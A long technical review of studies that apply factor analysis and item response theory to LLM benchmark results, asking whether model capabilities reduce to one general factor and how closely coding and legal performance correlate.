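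The five models with the highest scores on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component therefore seems to reflect developers' priorities more than a natural division between skills. It also doesn't separate coding from everything else, since the coding benchmarks Aider polyglot and SWE-bench Verified have clear positive weights on the first component and are not among the main weights on the second. The result is also tentative because many models had no score on many benchmarks. Epoch AI filled the gaps with averages from the five most similar models, so differences in which benchmarks each developer's models were tested on could affect a component this small.

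*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the dominant dimension is weakening. Across 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. A rough calculation suggests that four unrelated benchmarks would give about 60% by chance with four models, so we can't tell from the 64% figure whether scores still rise and fall together.

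Maimon and colleagues found the most dimensions. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks, from sentiment analysis to graduate-level science, and kept eight factors, including long-document comprehension, questions in specialised fields, and precision. The factors are fairly stable, since all eight reappeared in nearly the same form when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random. They describe eight as a balance between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and don't claim it is the one correct number.

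Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A September 2026 extension of the index has four axes, which cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. It was much better than a single axis at predicting scores left out of the fitting. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs gave different axes until the developers added assumptions, such as that a new release usually improves on the last. They also included human test-takers, who find the abstract puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. Some of the need for extra axes may therefore come from differences between people and models rather than among models.

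### Why the count runs from one to eight

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Rule for the number of dimensions | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then quality of fit | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Share of variance | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
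| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser rule | 1 |

The rule for deciding how many dimensions to keep explains part of the range. The Kaiser rule keeps a dimension only if it accounts for at least as much variance as one benchmark, which is 20% of the total in Krakauer's table of five but only 2.3% in Maimon and colleagues' table of 44. Krakauer's second dimension held 6.6% of the variance, so it was dropped. In a table of 44 benchmarks, a dimension with the same share would have an eigenvalue of 2.9, well above the cutoff of 1. Krakauer's single factor and Maimon and colleagues' eight could therefore be consistent with each other.

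Other rules for choosing the number of dimensions give different answers. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted models with one to twelve dimensions and selected four. Ilić and Gignac cite an estimate that parallel analysis gives the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

The choice of benchmarks matters as much. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) analysed ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that one component explained 95% of the variance in scores. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks modelled on human cognitive tests, such as learning lists of words. The first component explained only 39% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported keeping two components. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, scores on pattern puzzles shown as images had a correlation of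 only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, though the comparison covered ten models at most.

A sample that runs from tiny models to the largest ones will show a strong general factor, because the weakest models do badly at everything. Differences in size and release date both widen the range of ability, and could account for much of the correlation. Including specialised models instead makes separate dimensions easier to see, as with the programming component in Ruan and colleagues' study. Large samples can also be less varied than they look. Hardy and colleagues point out that many of their 4,000 entries are modified copies of a few base models.

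To estimate reliability, though, an assessor needs the correlation between domains more than the number of factors, because two benchmarks can belong mainly to different, uncorrelated factors and still be strongly correlated. Suppose that coding has loadings of 0.85 on one factor and 0.4 on another, and that law has the reverse. Most researchers would call the first a coding factor and the second a legal one. But the correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.85, or 0.68, which happens to match Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in different categories. Finding eight factors is therefore not evidence that failure rates in different domains are independent.

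### Coding and law

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for law. Applying the figure of 0.68 to coding and law therefore assumes that law is about as closely related to coding as mathematics and reasoning are. If so, coding scores only partly predict performance in law. For example, if failure rates in law had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models, knowing a model's coding score would reduce the uncertainty about its law failure rate to about 7 points.

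Several of the larger tables include legal tests, but these tests don't behave like a single domain. In Maimon and colleagues' analysis, three legal tests load mainly on three different factors. Contract-NLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a contract supports a statement, groups with everyday language tasks such as classifying film reviews. LegalBench groups with medical exams, and Legal-Support, which concerns how well a case supports an argument, groups with graduate-level science. *LexGenius* (2025) compared 20 legal abilities across twelve models and found that most correlated weakly with each other. The paper's interpretation is that the abilities are distinct, but noisy scores or a small sample could also produce weak correlations.

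How closely law scores track scores in other subjects seems to depend on the kind of test. In Ilić and Gignac's table, a composite of international law, business ethics and philosophy correlates at 0.98 with a health composite and at 0.84 with a composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) ranked models in many exam subjects and compared each ranking with one for general ability. The rank correlation was 0.993 for professional law but only 0.442 for college mathematics. The method pools information across subjects, which probably makes most of these rank correlations too high. Still, both results suggest that models' scores on multiple-choice law exams closely follow their general level.

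In Burnell and colleagues' study, scores on legal reasoning tests correlated less with other scores. The LSAT, the American law school admission test, had a loading of only 0.46 on the reasoning factor and almost none on the others. The loadings and the correlations between factors imply a correlation of about 0.44 between the LSAT and GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and about 0.69 between GSM8K and LegalSupport, another legal reasoning test. The LSAT's correlations may be low simply because the models of 2022 and early 2023 were mostly guessing, and scores from guessing don't correlate with other scores.

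Combining these results doesn't give a correlation between coding and law, because two domains' correlations with a third don't determine their correlation with each other. If law correlated with mathematics at 0.84 and mathematics with coding at 0.68 in the same set of models, the correlation between law and coding could be anything from 0.17 to 0.97.

Only a few studies have compared models on both law and software. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, includes law and software engineering among its six domains. Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable model in both, while other models led in business, health and science. This is consistent with scores in law and software engineering rising and falling together, but one model leading in both is very little evidence. The software questions also test knowledge rather than coding, and a model can know a lot about software and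 still write faulty code.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this directly. It correlates scores on a test about laws that have changed over time with scores on general science and reasoning benchmarks and on a coding benchmark. The comparison with coding covers only ten configurations, some of which may be the same model with different settings. Even with ten independent models, an observed correlation of 0.68 would have a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to distinguish a weak link from a very strong one.

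Krakauer's data show that the answer can depend heavily on which models are in the sample. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, correlates at just 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and Krakauer suggests that writing code and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But among the 19 models with complete results, HumanEval and the original MMLU both have such high weights on the first component that their correlation must be about 0.9. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are similar, so the most likely reason for the difference is that developers report MMLU-Pro mainly for recent models, almost all of which do well on HumanEval. A correlation of about 0.7 between coding and law is a reasonable starting point for an assessor who knows nothing about a model. The right figure is probably lower if the model is known to be among the best current ones, but these studies don't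 show how much lower.

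## Does one dominant factor mean one underlying ability?

A dominant factor could appear because every task requires the same ability, because a common cause such as model size raises many separate abilities at once, or because tasks use largely overlapping sets of small skills. The correlation between coding and law is the same in each case, so the explanation doesn't matter to an assessor who knows nothing about the model. It matters when the assessor knows the model's size or age, or knows that its developer put a lot of work into code and none into law.

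### Larger and newer models do better at everything

Differences in size or release date could make scores correlate across a leaderboard even if coding and law had nothing else in common. Statisticians can remove a common cause by predicting each score from it and then correlating the errors of the predictions. If x and y are the two scores, z is the common cause and the predictions are linear, the correlation that remains is

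$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If coding and law scores correlate at 0.64 and model size explains 30% of the variance in each, controlling for size leaves a correlation of (0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.49. Size would have to explain 64% of the variance in each score to account for the whole correlation.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found something close to this in real data from 4,395 openly available models. The models answered 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical expressions and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between two sets was 0.64. For each set, Kearns fitted a scaling law, an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).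 The curves explained between 12% and 52% of the variance. The correlations between the remaining errors were slightly negative for a few pairs of sets, but their average was 0.48, three quarters of the original figure.

The figure of 0.48 doesn't apply directly to coding and law, because all 19 sets come from one benchmark and have the same multiple-choice format. Parameter count also doesn't capture the amount or quality of a model's training text, which can differ widely between models of the same size. More or better text could also raise all the scores together.

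Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory, a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 sets, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the sets share. In Kearns's model, which includes size and rescales the scores, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. But a version that rescaled the scores and left size out also gave 41%, so including size made almost no difference. The drop came from the rescaling, which corrects for guessing and stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale.

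*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead of parameter counts, which commercial developers rarely publish. The scores came from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which runs every test itself. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work such as handling requests from bank customers. The other eight cover science, factual knowledge, programming, long documents and following instructions. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

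The average rank correlation was 0.79, the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported keeping one factor. Zhu still extracted three factors to measure the influence of release date, because a single factor's share of the variance explained by factors is always 100%. The first factor's share was 74.5%, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

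That drop of 14.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so it could be zero or twice as large. Zhu had decided in advance that a drop of 15 points would count as substantial, and reported that the result narrowly missed this threshold. Zhu had based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns, in which correcting for size had lowered a factor's share from 72% to 41%.

The first factor's share is sensitive to small changes in the sample. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the sample shrank from 96 to 89, but the share rose from 74.5% to 90.2% and the drop after adjusting for date grew to 24.1 points. The first factor was also a poor summary of general ability. Alone, it explained only 11% of the variance in economic scores that Zhu had held out of the analysis, while a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77%.

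The test with hidden scores is better evidence on whether one dimension is enough. Zhu took one benchmark at a time, hid its scores for a fifth of the models and predicted them from the same models' results on the other eleven. With ridge regression, a linear method, three factors explained 81% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, compared with 77% for the plain average. The gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance. With scores scaled to a variance of 1, three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055), and five factors reduced it by 0.059. Predictions for the eight other benchmarks improved about as much as those for the economic ones.

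Methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by thresholds, gave the opposite result, with squared error rising by about 0.2 when three factors replaced the average. The linear results deserve more weight, because the tree methods predicted the economic scores less well with either summary and 96 models are few for methods of this kind. Part of the linear gain may still come from nearly duplicate tests. When Zhu hid the scores on Terminal-Bench v2.1, which tests command-line work, a harder set of Terminal-Bench tasks remained among the predictors, and three factors can give a closely related test more weight than an average can.

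The extra dimensions in Zhu's data don't match the usual domain labels. After the time trend was removed and three factors were extracted, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor, but so did a test of factual knowledge. That factor also correlated at 0.67 with another that consisted mostly of a physics test.

Krakauer also removed the time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Release date explained between 47% of the variance in scores (on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions). After the adjustment, the average correlation was 0.71, and all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated. Krakauer compares this with an average of 0.82 before the adjustment, but the 0.82 comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. For the original five, the first component's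 90% share of the variance implies an average of about 0.87 before the adjustment, so removing the time trend lowered the average correlation by more than the published comparison suggests.

Later models have better training data and methods, as Zhu points out, so the time trend partly reflects real differences in ability. The adjusted figure, with that trend removed, is the correlation among models of about the same age. Assessors almost always know when a model came out, so they need that figure more than the raw one.

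### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest while developers all built larger versions of the same design, and weakened when they began to specialise. On the five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released over the following six months. Both periods are short, so the trend over time can't explain much of the correlation within either one.

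Seven models are too few to establish a decline. If two benchmarks had a true correlation of 0.8, samples of seven models would give values from about 0.1 to 0.97. The average over ten pairs varies less than a single pair, but all ten pairs use the same seven models. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, their scores differ less and chance accounts for more of the remaining difference, which lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

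The make-up of the factor changed very little as models were added. Krakauer measured each change in the benchmarks' weights on the first component as an angle. With four benchmarks, the angle never exceeded 0.6 degrees. With five, adding the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 turned the component by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer calls this a great rotation and treats it as the most consequential result, but the weights before and after it have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the complete sample turns the component by 5.6 degrees, so much of the effect comes from one unusual model.

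Krakauer also reports that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. After the first component was subtracted from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Such trade-offs would matter for reliability because a model unusually good at one kind of task for its general level would tend to be worse at others.

But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights on the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five equally variable benchmarks, this makes the average correlation −1/4 regardless of the underlying abilities, so Krakauer's −0.24 is not evidence of trade-offs.

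The pairs that differ most from −0.25 are more informative. GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems) still correlated at 0.53, and competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond (science) at 0.59. This suggests that school mathematics may group with coding, and harder mathematics with science. The grouping is uncertain with only 19 models, but it is another sign that skills may not divide by domain label.

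### Overlapping skills can imitate a general ability

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he explained this with a general factor. He later argued that a constant ratio between the figures in any two columns of the correlation table proved that the factor exists. A single factor would produce this pattern because it makes each correlation the product of the two tests' loadings on it.

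In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) produced almost the same pattern with dice. He imagined ten tests, each scored by adding up the numbers on a set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 counted towards several, but none counted towards more than five, so the tests had no general factor. Their correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a set of tests that did have one, and Thomson calculated that telling the two sets apart would take results from more than a thousand people. He and his students then threw all the dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's test for a general factor.

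The calculation behind this is short. If two tests have l dice in common, and m and k dice of their own, the correlation between their totals is

$$r=\frac{l}{\sqrt{(l+m)(l+k)}}$$

The dice that two tests share make their totals rise and fall together, and the other dice add independent variation. In one of Thomson's pairs, one test used 20 dice and the other used 21, with five in common, which gives a correlation of 0.24.

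Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice deliberately. A version in which each test uses a random set of elements avoids this objection. Suppose language models have 100 small skills, a model's level on one skill is unrelated to its level on any other, and each benchmark uses a random 70 of them. Any two benchmarks will share about 49 skills, because 70% of 70% is 49%. The expected correlation is then 49/70, or 0.7. The overlap would usually be between 45 and 53 skills, so most correlations would lie between 0.64 and 0.76.

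This correlation is close to the one found on leaderboards between benchmarks in different categories, and it arises without any general ability. With twelve such benchmarks, the first principal component would account for about 73% of the variance, not far below Zhu's 79%. Yet all twelve would share only one or two of the 100 skills.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If one benchmark uses a share p of the skills and another uses a share q, the expected correlation is

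$$r=\frac{pq}{\sqrt{pq}}=\sqrt{p}\,\sqrt{q}$$

This is a product of two numbers, one for each benchmark, just as in a model with a single factor. A factor analysis would therefore find a general factor with loadings of √p and √q. A benchmark that uses 70% of the skills would have a loading of 0.84. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived this approach for human test scores. According to a later comparison, *Measuring mental capacity*, Thomson's and Spearman's models can't be distinguished statistically but imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

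*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking beyond correlations. If a few factors determine the expected scores on many tests, those scores must lie on a flat surface with only as many dimensions as there are factors. Thomson's model doesn't require this. Language models can take a test many times, so researchers could average out most of the noise and check whether the scores lie on such a surface. A skill that only one benchmark requires would also move scores off the surface, so the check would need several benchmarks for each domain.

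Thomson warned against concluding that general ability is a fiction, since his dice showed only that the correlations can't prove that it exists. His model also doesn't support treating coding and law as independent. For overlap alone to produce a correlation of 0.7, the two domains would need to have 70% of their skills in common, whereas Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe largely separate skills. If only 10 of each domain's 70 skills were common to both, the correlation would be 0.14.

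Common causes and large numbers of skills can also work together. Suppose that coding and law each use 70 skills, that none of these are the same, and that size or good training data makes any two skills correlate very slightly, at 0.05. Adding up n skills averages out what is peculiar to each and keeps what they have in common, so the correlation between the totals is much higher:

$$r=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{70\times 0.05}{1+69\times 0.05}\approx 0.79$$

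Here ρ is the correlation between individual skills. In the earlier example of separate networks for code and contracts, the two failure rates would therefore be closely linked even if the developer's resources affected each skill only slightly.

### Related models and noisy rankings

Most of these calculations treat each model as a separate observation, although many entries on an open leaderboard are modified copies of others. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication. It makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases them towards the strengths and weaknesses of the most-copied model families.

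The loss of information can be large. The leaderboard that Kearns used had 4,576 entries from 64 architectures, or about 70 per architecture. If shared architecture explained 10% of the variance in a score, the entries would provide about as much information for estimating an average as 570 independent models. If it explained half, the equivalent would be about 130. Even 130 independent models are enough to establish that correlations are positive, but a leaderboard with thousands of entries may be much weaker evidence about the second or third factor than its size suggests.

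Hardy and colleagues also divided the variation in scores among its sources. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks accounted for 43%. The contributor, a stand-in for training data, computing power and methods that the leaderboard doesn't record, accounted for about 9%, compared with 4% for architecture and 2% for type of tuning. The last three figures count only effects that apply to all benchmarks alike. Contributor effects that differed between benchmarks accounted for another 4%, so differences between contributors seem to affect the benchmarks mostly together.

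Tuning had the opposite pattern, with 5% of the variation coming from its effects on particular benchmarks and 2% from its effect on all of them. Many combinations of contributor, architecture and tuning have few models or none, so Hardy and colleagues treat the finer divisions as descriptive. The contrast is still plausible, because a developer's resources and general competence would affect every benchmark, while training a model to follow instructions would mainly affect tests of following instructions.

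After Hardy and colleagues accounted for these influences, models with ten times as many parameters still scored about 1.05 units higher on the general factor, and this difference varied little between contributors. On the factors specific to each benchmark, the difference was 0.52 for MMLU-Pro and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five. Size therefore mainly raises what the benchmarks have in common. Thomson's model could explain this as well as a single ability could, since a larger network might be better at most of the small skills.

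When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard's models by their estimated level on the general factor, the new order had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the original. But only one of the models in the original top 1% was still there, while 64% of those in the bottom 1% stayed there. Hardy and colleagues attribute the reshuffling at the top to noise in the leaderboard. Part of it is probably because the new ranking measures something different. A model that reached the top through one exceptional benchmark score would fall even if all its scores were accurate.

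Under either explanation, a high rank among leading models on one test is weak evidence of a high rank on another, because the differences in their general level are small compared with noise and with strengths on particular benchmarks.

### One deep ability, or many that developers improve together

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the dominant factor. The "deep" reading is that one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that one ability. The "contingent" reading is that the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both cases.

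The history of AI has examples of both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next piece of text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

Suppose a developer works only on coding for a year and raises its model's coding score by 10 points. On the deep reading, the model's law score should rise by a similar amount, because the developer could only improve coding by raising the ability that law also depends on. On the contingent reading, the law score shouldn't change.

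Under Thomson's model of overlapping skills, the result falls in between and depends on which skills the developer improved. If the work improved all 70 coding skills equally, the law score would rise by about 7 points, because 49 of the 70 skills used in law are also coding skills. If it improved only the 21 coding skills that law doesn't use, the law score wouldn't change. Leaderboard scores from before the year began would be identical in these cases.

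Epoch AI regards Anthropic's Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic focused on multi-step coding tasks, and its models became very good at them without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material, such as simulated tasks from particular industries, which would be wasteful if progress in one area carried over fully to the rest. Epoch AI notes that they might do this even if much of the progress does carry over.

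The strict version of the deep reading is that there is a single ability and nothing else. This is hard to reconcile with the updates described earlier, in which Llama got better at three subjects and worse at physics, because a change in a single ability should move all four scores in the same direction. Zhu's small but consistent gain from using several factors also counts against the strict version.

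The strict contingent reading does not easily explain Kearns's data. Few customers pay for the ability to spot sarcasm or answer questions about a table of penguins, and thousands of contributors are unlikely to have worked on each skill separately. Yet scores on such tasks correlated at 0.48 on average after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Some contributors may have trained on the whole benchmark, and the shared question format must account for part of the correlation, but some improvement probably carries over between tasks that nobody worked on.

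Epoch AI proposes to test the two readings with a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose questions were not in any training data. If scores on it followed general capability, that would favour the deep reading. But outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it saw in training. Benchmarks on which the best models fail also attract more attention, so the well-known examples of unusual tasks are a biased selection. The contingent reading predicts results like the near-zero correlation for puzzles shown as images, but that correlation comes from too few models to settle the matter.

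The correlation that remains after adjusting for size or date is good evidence that failure rates are linked among models whose developers tried to make them good at everything. It is still useful to an assessor who knows a model's age, and it holds whether the cause is one ability, overlapping skills or the developer's general competence. The cause does matter for a model whose developer neglected law. Unless the strict deep reading is right, an assessor who applies the leaderboard correlation to such a model will expect too much of it in law. The error will be larger if more of the model's coding score comes from work on coding alone.

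## What do answers to single questions reveal about separate skills?

A benchmark average can hide separate skills. Suppose two models each solve 50 of 100 planning questions. One solves only the questions about the next step, and the other only those about distant consequences. A factor analysis of benchmark averages would treat them as equally good planners.

### The chance of success on one question

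Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each question, or item, a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of success, and a model one unit below it has a 27% chance. If a is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%. Some versions add a minimum chance of success, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing.

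The multidimensional form gives each model several abilities, and researchers have to decide how these combine. In the compensatory version the abilities add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. In the noncompensatory version the model needs every ability, so the separate chances multiply:

$$P_{\text{comp}}=\sigma(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2-d),\qquad P_{\text{noncomp}}=\sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2-b_2)$$

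Deciding whether a program breaks the terms of its software licence requires reading code and knowing some law. In this example, both weights are 1, the combined difficulty d is 2, and both separate difficulties are 0.

| Model | Coding ability | Legal ability | Compensatory | Noncompensatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 1 | 1 | 50% | 53% |
| Coding specialist | 3 | −1 | 50% | 26% |
| Specialist after more coding training | 5 | −1 | 88% | 27% |

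In the compensatory version, more coding training raises the specialist's chance of success from 50% to 88%. In the noncompensatory version, it barely helps, because weak legal knowledge keeps the chance below 27% however well the model codes. If such questions appeared in a coding benchmark, weak legal knowledge would cause many of the failures attributed to coding.

Adding abilities almost always improves the fit to the answers used for fitting, so it is again better to compare the versions by how well they predict hidden answers.

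### Two abilities within planning

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for separate skills within one domain, planning. They used ACPBench Hard, which has 1,040 questions in eight equal groups. Some groups require reasoning about the next step, as in listing every action that is possible now, while others require reasoning about everything that could ever happen, as in naming an action that can never become possible. For the main comparison, they tested nine models in three ways: answering directly, reasoning first, and keeping notes in a scratchpad.

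Two noncompensatory abilities, where strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other, predicted hidden answers better than one ability did. The average probability given to the actual result (a geometric mean) rose from about 70% to 72%, and the share of results predicted correctly rose from 84.7% to 86.1%. Four abilities did slightly better than two. Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning, which covers single steps, and structural enumeration, which covers what is reachable at all. Larger models were better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration. A single ability doesn't easily explain that difference, though nearly all the models failed the hardest group of questions, so size could make little difference there.

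The evidence that the abilities can't make up for each other is weaker. Huang and colleagues conclude that the two abilities aren't interchangeable because a version that let one ability make up for the other predicted hardly better than a single ability. But that version gives both abilities the same weight on every question, so only their sum matters and the version is one-dimensional. A fair test would let the weights differ between questions.

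The case for exactly two abilities is also doubtful. Huang and colleagues rely partly on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily in larger samples. Their published values imply a sample size of 9. If the sample size were 27, the number of combinations of model and test condition, the criterion would favour one ability. The Akaike criterion, which doesn't depend on sample size, favours two.

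They also tried to supply the second ability by giving Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B a verified list of what is reachable in each problem. Its success rate rose from 57% to 70% on questions about which facts can become true. On two other groups of questions that they assign to the same ability, it went from 54% to 52% and from 7% to 10%. If all three groups depended mainly on one missing ability, the list should have helped more on the other two.

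Answer format may account for part of the second dimension. Models that reasoned first were right 63% of the time when asked whether a particular action can ever become possible, but 3% of the time when they had to name an impossible action themselves. Much of the 63% comes from guessing, but finding an answer is also a different task from checking one. The dimensions separate types of question within planning, which most people would consider a single domain.

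### Science and non-science questions in MMLU

The MMLU exam has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used the answers of 1,000 openly available models to estimate two abilities for each model, one for the 19 subjects in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another for the remaining 38.

The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965. A simpler method, which corrects the correlation between scores for noise, gave 0.977 (interval 0.974 to 0.980). The abilities are therefore distinguishable but very closely related. The models ranged from about 3 million to more than 180 billion parameters, so the correlation would probably be lower among models of similar quality.

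Modeling separate abilities also slightly improved the prediction of hidden answers. The total log probability of 703,696 hidden answers rose by 243.6. That is far more than chance would produce, but it would raise a typical predicted probability only from 70% to about 70.02%. The gain per answer in the planning study was about ninety times as large, even though all of its questions came from one domain.

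Paquin and Jain also asked why some questions are harder than others. They argue that MMLU mainly tests recall of facts, so its average is a poor guide to reasoning, but their evidence is thin. Nine features of a question's wording, including an estimate of how many reasoning steps it needs, explained 3.3% of the variance in difficulty. Length in words explained 0.6%, and eight features of the answer options explained 6.8%. Questions estimated to need more reasoning steps were harder, by almost the same amount in STEM and non-STEM subjects. After strict corrections, the effect of only one feature clearly differed between the two groups. A high density of names and other specific entities made STEM questions harder but had no effect elsewhere.

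Subject alone explained about 13.5% of the variance in difficulty, so most of the variation is between questions in the same subject. A question can be harder for every model without needing a different skill, so differences in difficulty don't imply separate abilities.

### One ability per subject?

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, tested whether one ability is enough to explain the answers within each of the 57 subjects. They combined data from about 6,480 models, which included the probability each model gave to the correct option, with data from 79 models that showed only whether each answer was right or wrong. For each subject, they measured how far the correlations between questions were from those a single factor could produce.

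A single ability describes some subjects much better than others. The typical discrepancy was 0.07 in high-school psychology and marketing, but 0.19 in abstract algebra and 0.20 in moral scenarios. The models may have been guessing in algebra, so the larger discrepancy there doesn't show that algebra needs several abilities. In high-school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, meaning that stronger models were no more likely to get them right.

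The form of the data also affects these diagnostics. Takayama and Shimizu simulated answers from models with only one ability. The first principal component explained all of the variance between questions when they recorded exact probabilities, but only 49% when they recorded right and wrong answers. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that about half of the variance came from other abilities. Takayama and Shimizu didn't test whether adding abilities would improve the prediction of hidden answers.

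### Predicting tasks that a model has not attempted

The studies of planning and MMLU hid scattered answers, so the researchers could still predict each one using the same model's other answers to the same kind of question. Predicting a model's legal results from its coding results is harder. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding, reading and finance. They estimated the properties of the questions from the answers of 55 models. They then gave each of the other ten models a few questions from some tasks and used its answers to predict its scores on tasks it had not attempted.

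With 16 well-chosen questions, the predicted scores on 112 unseen tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and with 128 questions the error fell below 6 points. These predictions were more accurate than assuming that a new model would match the average earlier model. HIP-LLM can't make such predictions across domains.

Krumdick and colleagues' method gives every model a general ability that affects all questions, plus further abilities whose effect varies by question. With 16 questions, it was about as accurate as a version with one ability. With 128, it was more accurate on every task, with a particularly clear gain in competition mathematics. But the extra abilities barely helped predict the rest of a single benchmark from a sample of it: with 128 questions, the error was 3.38 points with several abilities and 3.41 with one.

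The extra abilities therefore seem to describe differences between tasks more than within them. Krumdick and colleagues don't name these abilities or show that they correspond to subjects. They also left reasoning models out of the main analysis, and their sample again mixes very small models with large commercial ones. In another test of a multidimensional method, *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) found that predictions worked well for new questions of a familiar kind but less consistently when the kind of task changed.

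### Where the boundaries lie

Some of the clearest divisions between skills fall within a single domain. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the answers of 134 models to 5,055 questions from safety benchmarks. Predictions for models left out of the fitting improved sharply up to three dimensions and only slightly with a fourth. One dimension was how strictly models refuse requests. Two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests had loadings of 0.92 and 0.90 on this dimension, while a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful had a loading of −0.64. Models that do well on the first kind of test therefore tend to do worse on the second. If an assessor put both kinds in one "safety" domain, HIP-LLM would model this negative relationship as positive.

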